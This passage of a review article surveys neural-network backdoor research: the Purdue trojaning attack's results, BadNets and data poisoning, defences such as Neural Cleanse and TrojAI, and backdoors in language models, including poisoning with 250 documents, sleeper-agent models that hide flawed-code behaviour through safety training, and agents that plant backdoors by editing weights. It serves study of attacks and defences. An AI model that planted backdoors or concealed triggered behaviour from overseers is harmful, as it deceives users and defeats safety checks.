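In the main demonstration, the attacker wants the face model to identify anyone wearing the trigger as the actor A.J. Buckley. The trojaned model still recognised the actress Abigail Breslin in a picture without the trigger. With the trigger added, it identified Breslin as Buckley with 0.83 confidence, and Jennifer Lopez and Ridley Scott, whom it had not been trained to recognise, as Buckley with 0.99 confidence.

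The headline version succeeded on 95.5% of stamped known faces and 100% of stamped strangers. Clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points, from 78.0% to 75.4%. These figures match the Apple-logo trigger in the detailed results, a selection of which follows, in per cent:

| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Success on known faces | Success on strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple logo | 75.4 | 95.5 | 100 |
| Square | 71.7 | 86.8 | 100 |
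| Watermark across the picture | 74.8 | 59.1 | 100 |
| 4% of the picture | 55.2 | 71.5 | 100 |
| 10% of the picture | 78.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Opaque | 72.0 | 98.8 | 100 |
| 50% transparent | 72.0 | 59.2 | 98.7 |
| 70% transparent | 71.8 | 36.2 | 91.0 |

The attack's success rate hardly varies with trigger size on faces of people the model wasn't trained to recognize, so faces of people it was trained to recognize are the more informative test. The smallest trigger also reduced accuracy on clean images the most, by nearly 23 points. An attacker who chose a small trigger to avoid notice would therefore have had trouble hiding the backdoor from an ordinary accuracy test.

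The paper's overview lists the main trigger as 70% transparent, but that figure is probably its opacity, which would make the trigger 30% transparent. A 70% transparent trigger succeeded only 36.2% of the time. In the detailed results, the 30% transparent trigger has the same clean accuracy and the same two success rates as the square, which suggests that the researchers compared the shapes at 30%. Liu and colleagues' code instructions also fit these results, since they define a transparency of 0 as a solid trigger and 1 as no trigger. A reader who took the overview literally would think that a very faint trigger worked almost every time.

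In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues independently tested two of the released face models. The square trigger worked 99.9% of the time and the watermark 97.6%, far above the 59.1% that Liu and colleagues report for the watermark. The trigger sizes that Wang and colleagues give imply solid stamps, which would explain much of the difference. They also found that much smaller patterns elsewhere in the picture set off the same backdoors.

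### How long the attack takes

Liu and colleagues' timings for the face model add up to more than three and a half days, with 12.7 minutes to compute the trigger, 5,000 minutes to rebuild the training data and 218 minutes to retrain. They write in the paper that the attack can trojan a very complex model "within a single day", but in their conference slides they say "several days" and add that the laptop had no GPU.

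Computing substitute pictures for 2,622 people took most of that time, at almost two minutes per person. The other four models have far fewer outputs, and the whole attack took between about 100 minutes and seven hours on each. The claim therefore holds for those models, and it would probably have held for the face model too with a GPU.

### Speech, age, film reviews and driving

Liu and colleagues attacked four other kinds of model. The table gives their results in per cent and the losses in percentage points. "Original" means the model's own data, and "external" means similar data from elsewhere. The accuracy column contains the trojaned models' scores, as the paper's list of definitions and face results show, although its text attributes them to the models without the trojan.

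| Model | Trigger | Clean accuracy | Loss | Success, original | Success, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | Short noise | 96 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Age from a face | Stamp | 55.6 | 0.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Attitude of a sentence | Five words | 75.5 | 3.5 | 90.8 | 88.6 |

The speech model recognises the digits zero to nine, and the trigger is a hiss at the start of the recording. With a shorter hiss, 5% of the recording's length, the attack worked on 82.8% of the original recordings and lowered clean accuracy by seven percentage points.

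The age model places a face in one of eight age ranges, and in one example the trigger made it classify a woman over 60 as a child of two or younger. The trojaned model's accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Researchers in this field also use a looser score that accepts a neighbouring age range, and this fell by 8.5 points, according to an appendix to Liu and colleagues' technical report. The model was wrong about as often as before, but its mistakes were larger, so a user who checked both scores might have noticed a problem.

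The sentence model classifies sentences as positive or negative. The trigger was the words "trope", "everyday", "mythology", "sparkles" and "ruthless", starting at the 25th word. Liu and colleagues say they chose neutral words, though that is doubtful for "sparkles" and "ruthless". The success rate also needs a different baseline here, because they count every sentence with the trigger that the model classifies as positive, including any that were already positive. If half of them were, a model without the backdoor would score about 50%. The 75.3% for a one-word trigger, "affirming", is therefore a weak result.

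The driving model steers a car in a simulator by outputting a value from −1 to 1. The trigger is a billboard by the road. Liu and colleagues retrained the model to turn slightly right when the billboard was in view, and the repeated turns took the car off the road. The steering error stayed at 0.018 on the normal track and rose to 0.393 near the billboard.

All these triggers were digital. The researchers added the stamps to image files and the hiss to recordings by computer, and the billboard stood in a simulated landscape. The researchers didn't test a printed trigger worn in front of a camera or the hiss played to a microphone, so the results don't measure how well the attack works in a real building or car.

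### Persuading people to use the altered copy

The attacker also needs people to choose the altered model over the original. Liu and colleagues suggest including a public test's data in the retraining so that the altered model scores higher on that test. They say all four models retrained this way beat the originals, but the speech model only equalled its original. The age model gained 7.9 points and the face model 1.6. The backdoor became less reliable, and its success rate on known faces was 67.2%.

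For those four models, the attacker retrained on the original datasets, which the basic threat model rules out. A second experiment is closer to the intended situation. The researchers took two image classifiers, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, from a model-sharing site and added public ImageNet pictures to the retraining. VGG16's test score rose by 2.7 points and GoogLeNet's by 0.3, and the attack succeeded on 99% and 66.4% of stamped original pictures, respectively. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such gains come from overfitting to the test and don't make the model better on new inputs. They did not upload the trojaned versions, for security and ethical reasons.

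### From age to gender

Liu and colleagues also tested transfer learning by retraining the last two layers of a trojaned age model to recognise gender. The target label, an age range, no longer existed, so they measured how often the trigger caused a wrong answer.

| Starting model | Accuracy on plain faces (%) | Accuracy on stamped faces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 76.7 | 74.8 |
| Trojaned | 76.2 | 56.0 |

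With only two possible answers, 56.0% is close to chance if the test had about as many men as women. The trigger had left the model almost unable to do its new task.

This is an easier test for the attacker than the one in *BadNets*, where the user retrained all three fully connected layers. The last layer here, softmax, only turns scores into probabilities and has no weights, so the user retrained just one layer and kept most of the attacker's changes. When Pang and colleagues tested their version of the attack on an unchanged task, it succeeded 89.6% of the time after the user retrained only the final classifier and 27.1% after the user retrained the whole network.

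### Two attempts at a defence

Feature squeezing is a defence against adversarial examples that simplifies each input before it reaches the model, to try to destroy any finely tuned pattern. Liu and colleagues tried two versions on the face model. One reduces the number of colours, and the other blurs the image by replacing each pixel with the median of a small window around it. For the median version, they had the attacker also retrain the model on blurred ordinary pictures with wrong labels, so that a user who blurred the inputs would lose accuracy on ordinary pictures as well.

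| Treatment | Clean accuracy (%) | Success on known faces (%) | Success on strangers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (colour test) | 71.75 | 83.65 | 100 |
| 3 bits per colour | 69.4 | 86.4 | 100 |
| 1 bit per colour | 30.4 | 96.65 | 100 |
| None (median test) | 68.95 | 86.2 | 100 |
| 3 × 3 window | 67.35 | 72.2 | 100 |
| 5 × 5 window | 65.4 | 62.65 | 100 |
| 8 × 8 window | 59.9 | 52.1 | 98 |

Reducing the colours made the attack more successful. Liu and colleagues say that the median filter lowers attack success and clean accuracy by similar amounts, but in their results the 5 × 5 window lowers success on known faces by more than 23 points and clean accuracy by less than four. A user might accept that loss of accuracy, but the backdoor would still work on most known faces and all unknown ones, so the filter would not stop an intruder unknown to the model.

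Liu and colleagues proposed a different defence: collecting a model's wrong answers and counting how often each label appears. The clean face model's errors were spread almost evenly over the labels, while the attacker's target label dominated the trojaned model's errors. They reported similar patterns for their other trojaned models. They did not specify whether the errors came from plain inputs, stamped inputs or both. This matters because a user who doesn't know the trigger can only collect errors on plain inputs, and a well-made backdoor should have little effect on those.

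Wang and colleagues found that the method consistently failed on one of their infected models, a German traffic sign classifier that they had backdoored using the *BadNets* attack. It would also find little in an all-to-all attack like the one on handwritten digits, where the wrong answers are spread over all ten labels.

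## What did the field take from the two papers, and what did it revise?

Later researchers kept the goal that the two papers share. They mainly changed the assumptions about what the attacker can do. A third paper from 2017 described an attacker who never trains the model or has access to it, and researchers now study much the same threat to language models.

### Three attackers

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) considered an attacker who can only slip a few examples into someone else's training data, such as a dishonest member of the team that collects pictures for a company's face recognition system.

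| | *BadNets* (outsourced training) | *Trojaning Attack* | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Has the user's data and can add anything to it | Has none, and computes substitutes | Can't see it, but adds a few examples |
| Control of training | Complete, within the user's architecture | None over the original training; retrains the later layers afterwards | None |
| Access to the model | Produces the weights | Can read and change every weight | None, and doesn't know the architecture |
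| Choice of trigger | Free | Chooses the shape and position; a search computes the pixels | Free, but it should be hard to notice |

Chen and colleagues trained face recognition models on about 600,000 pictures. Around 50 poisoned pictures with a common pattern, or about one in 12,000, gave an attack success rate above 90%. The *BadNets* digit experiments had poisoned at least one picture in ten. Chen and colleagues needed only five poisoned pictures when the backdoor had to respond just to inputs resembling one particular picture.

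The trigger could also be a physical object. In the main illustration, a face recognition system identifies different people as the target person when they wear one particular pair of reading glasses, but a different pair has no effect.

Chen and colleagues describe their assumptions as strictly weaker than those of earlier attacks, which need access to the model. The claim holds for *BadNets*. It is less clear for the Purdue attack, because that attacker needs only a publicly downloadable model, whereas Chen's needs a way to add examples to the victim's training data.

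In 2019, Gu and colleagues remarked that earlier work covered only fully outsourced training. As the table shows, this is true of the Maryland paper but not of the attack by Liu and colleagues at Purdue.

### Where the words came from

Gu and colleagues used the term "backdoor trigger", and Liu and colleagues wrote of a "trojan trigger", a "trojaned model" and "stamped" inputs. Chen and colleagues preferred "backdoor key", by analogy with the secret password that opens a backdoor in ordinary software. The field adopted "trigger". In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues when they define a backdoor attack, but use "trigger" in the definition.

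The Purdue paper and Chen's both use the term "attack success rate". Gu and colleagues instead reported the error rate against the attacker's labels, so a low number meant a successful attack. Some researchers have since tightened the measure. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts only cases where the trigger changes the model's behaviour to what the attacker wants. This avoids a problem in Liu and colleagues' results on film reviews, where sentences that the model already classified as positive could count as successes.

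Other terms stayed in use while the standard attack changed. Gu and colleagues named the "single target" attack, which makes a network mislabel one chosen class as another, and the "all-to-all" attack, which shifts every label. When Wang and colleagues reproduced *BadNets* for their defence, *Neural Cleanse*, they stamped the trigger on pictures from any class and gave them all the same label. None of the original digit or road-sign attacks worked this way. The Purdue attack aimed to send every stamped input to one label, so the "BadNets" in *Neural Cleanse* combines the original BadNets poisoning method with the Purdue goal. Wang and colleagues treat an attack on one source class, like the one on stop signs, as a special case, which they call a "partial" backdoor.

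Chen and colleagues used "Trojan attacks" for earlier work in which the attacker knows and controls the target model. Later work dropped this distinction between trojans and backdoors. By 2019, Wang and colleagues were writing of "backdoors or 'Trojans'", and the benchmark *TrojanZoo* has "trojan" in its name and "neural backdoors" in its subtitle. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, called its programme on the subject TrojAI. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), defines AI trojans as hidden backdoors that someone has deliberately put into a model.

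### Both attacks as tests for defences

An early defence, *Fine-Pruning*, came out in 2018 from a group that included some of the *BadNets* authors. It removes neurons that contribute little to normal classification because, as Reese and colleagues explain, the neurons behind a backdoor often activate independently of the ones that do the normal work. Wang and colleagues pointed out that the method assumes the user already knows the model is infected. When they tried it on a classifier of German road signs, accuracy also fell rapidly.

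*Neural Cleanse* (2019) aimed to detect whether a model has a backdoor. It relies on the idea that a backdoor gives every input a shortcut to the target label. Getting a backdoored model to label every picture a stop sign, for example, takes a change no larger than the trigger, while a clean model requires a large change.

For each label $y_t$, the defender searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to clean pictures $x$:

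$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f((1-m)\circ x + m\circ\Delta)\big) + \lambda |m|$$

Here $\Delta$ holds the colours of the pattern, and the mask $m$ sets how far each pixel of the pattern replaces the original. The first term is the model's error when $y_t$ is treated as the right answer. The second is the total size of the mask, and $\lambda$ balances the two. The defender then compares the mask sizes for all the labels and suspects any label whose mask is smaller than the median by more than twice the normal spread.

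The search in *Neural Cleanse* resembles the one Liu and colleagues used to compute their trigger, but it targets an output label rather than an inner neuron. When Liu and colleagues tried targeting an output, they mostly failed, which fits the reasoning behind *Neural Cleanse*, since their model had no shortcut to find.

Wang and colleagues tested their detection method on four models they had backdoored by poisoning and two trojaned face models that the Purdue group had released. The method flagged all six and none of the clean versions. In two of the infected models, it also flagged labels that had no backdoor, one label in one model and 23 in the other.

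Once the defender has found a pattern, they can repair the model by stamping the pattern on clean pictures, keeping the correct labels, and retraining. The next table compares this with retraining on clean pictures alone. Trigger sizes are in pixels and success rates are in per cent.

| Model | Attacker's trigger | Pattern found | Success before | After clean retraining | After retraining with the pattern |
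|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (*BadNets*) | 16 | 12 | 99.9 | 93.4 | 0.6 |
| German road signs (*BadNets*) | 16 | 15 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 0.1 |
| YouTube faces (*BadNets*) | 25 | 23 | 97.2 | 95.1 | 6.7 |
| PubFig faces (*BadNets*) | 576 | 171 | 97.0 | 93.3 | 6.1 |
| Trojaned faces, square | 3,481 | 311 | 99.9 | 10.9 | 3.7 |
| Trojaned faces, watermark | 3,598 | 574 | 97.6 | 0 | 0 |

For the *BadNets* models, the search found patterns that looked roughly like the attacker's trigger and were in the same place. For the trojaned models, it found much smaller patterns that looked different from the trigger and were elsewhere in the picture. The pattern was at least ten times smaller than the trigger for the square and about six times smaller for the watermark, although Wang and colleagues say it was at least ten times smaller for both.

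Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the models by removing the neurons that responded most to the pattern they had found. In the *BadNets* models, removing at most 8% of the neurons in one layer cut the attack's success to under 1%. The trojaned square model was harder to repair because the pattern they had found didn't match the attacker's trigger. Removing 30% of the neurons mostly disabled that pattern, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

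Wang and colleagues attribute the difference in the patterns to how each attack works. *BadNets* trains the network to recognise a particular stamp. The Purdue attack links a few inner neurons to the target label, so other patterns that activate those neurons can also set off the backdoor.

Retraining on clean data barely affected the *BadNets* backdoors but nearly or completely removed those in the trojaned networks. Wang and colleagues think this is because *BadNets* changes every layer, while the Purdue attack adjusts a few neurons that are easy to reset. The PubFig result doesn't fit this explanation well. That network's backdoor survived, even though its training changed only the last four layers and it has the same basic design as the trojaned networks.

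The substitute training data may be a better explanation. Liu and colleagues retrained their models on computed pictures, which lowered accuracy on real faces. Clean retraining then had many errors to correct, and it raised the square model's accuracy from 70.8% to 79.5%. The *BadNets* models already classified real pictures well, so clean retraining probably changed their weights very little.

Wang and colleagues measured some limits of their own method, *Neural Cleanse*. On German road signs, the outlier test failed when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture, or when more than eight of the 43 labels had their own backdoors. Detecting partial backdoors requires a separate search for each pair of labels, which worked on the one pair of digits they tried. They did not list the all-to-all attack among the harder cases they examined.

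### What detectors could do by 2026

IARPA announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and the organisers tested them on collections of clean and trojaned models. Xiangyu Zhang and Shiqing Ma, who co-wrote the Purdue paper, worked on one of the teams. The programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get models from others and can't examine the training data. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to cover removing trojans as well as finding them.

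According to Reese and colleagues, two main approaches to detection emerged:

- **Trigger inversion** works backwards to the trigger, as *Neural Cleanse* does. It was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's tests, especially as models grew, but it takes a lot of computation.
- **Weight analysis** looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models for comparison. On large models, the traces of a trojan become too faint.

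Detectors built for one kind of model often failed on another. The teams also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts a model learns by accident, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these too, so a working trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. The 23 extra labels that *Neural Cleanse* flagged in one face model may be early examples, since Wang and colleagues found that those labels were easier to reach than the rest.

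Removing a trojan completely without harming the model remains an unsolved problem. The programme's methods can weaken a trojan, but the defender can't be sure that none of it is left.

Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, which they say make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. *Neural Cleanse* checks each label in a fixed list by adjusting pixel values in small steps. A language model can write almost anything, so it has no short list of outputs to check. Text also consists of separate tokens that can't be adjusted this way, and the trigger may be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

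### Poisoned documents

Language models also made Chen's kind of attacker more realistic, because developers train them on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. But for some time, researchers assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models need more data, so on this assumption they should be harder to poison.

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested the assumption in October 2025. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Some training documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, which was meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

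The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

In two further experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, a chat model was fine-tuned to obey harmful requests when the trigger was present.

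Chen and colleagues had also stated their result as a number of examples, but only for a single size of training set. In the new experiments, the number needed hardly changed with the size of the training set. These experiments don't show that 250 documents are enough for every kind of backdoor, or for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. Producing gibberish is also a fairly simple behaviour to teach.

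How long such a backdoor lasts seems to depend on how it was made. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, and the rate depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. Other backdoors have been more durable. *Sleeper Agents*, a study described by Reese and colleagues, examined models that behaved helpfully when the prompt suggested the year was 2023 but put security flaws into code when it suggested 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training on prompts designed to provoke it sometimes made the model better at recognising its trigger, which hid the behaviour without removing it.

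### Editing the weights directly

Both of the original attacks planted the backdoor by training or retraining the model. Two papers from November 2026 dispense with training altogether:

- Zeng, Severi and colleagues, in *Lazare, veni foras*, found that editing fewer than ten neurons can give a capable AI agent a backdoor that makes it run an attacker's command.
- Dabholkar and colleagues found that commercially available AI agents can plant backdoors in models that process both images and text by editing their weights.

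Both groups also used AI agents to look for the damage. An agent built Zeng and colleagues a detector that flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones, without needing a clean copy for comparison. If one in 100 models on a sharing site had been edited this way, the detector would flag about ten clean models for each edited one it caught. In Dabholkar and colleagues' experiments, an agent that inspected only the weights identified every altered model and raised no false alarms, but the altered models came from just five originals.

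These detection results are better than the TrojAI findings on weight analysis would suggest, possibly because both are for models that someone had edited directly. Zeng and colleagues note that their edit changes a few weights by a lot, while ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly. A backdoor learned from poisoned text might not leave such a concentrated trace.

Still, the results weaken Liu and colleagues' argument that nobody can inspect a network's weights the way an analyst reads code. Zeng and colleagues recommend treating weights like code and auditing them before use. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) likewise describes the edits as detectable by leading AI agents.

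Zeng and colleagues hid their backdoor in dormant neurons, which have almost no effect on the model's normal output, and the agents in Dabholkar and colleagues' study often chose inactive or weakly active neurons as well. The search for inactive sections that Gu and colleagues proposed in *BadNets* in 2017 would include the edited neurons, because they stay close to zero on ordinary inputs. But clean models have dormant neurons too, so an inspector would still have to work out which ones had been changed.
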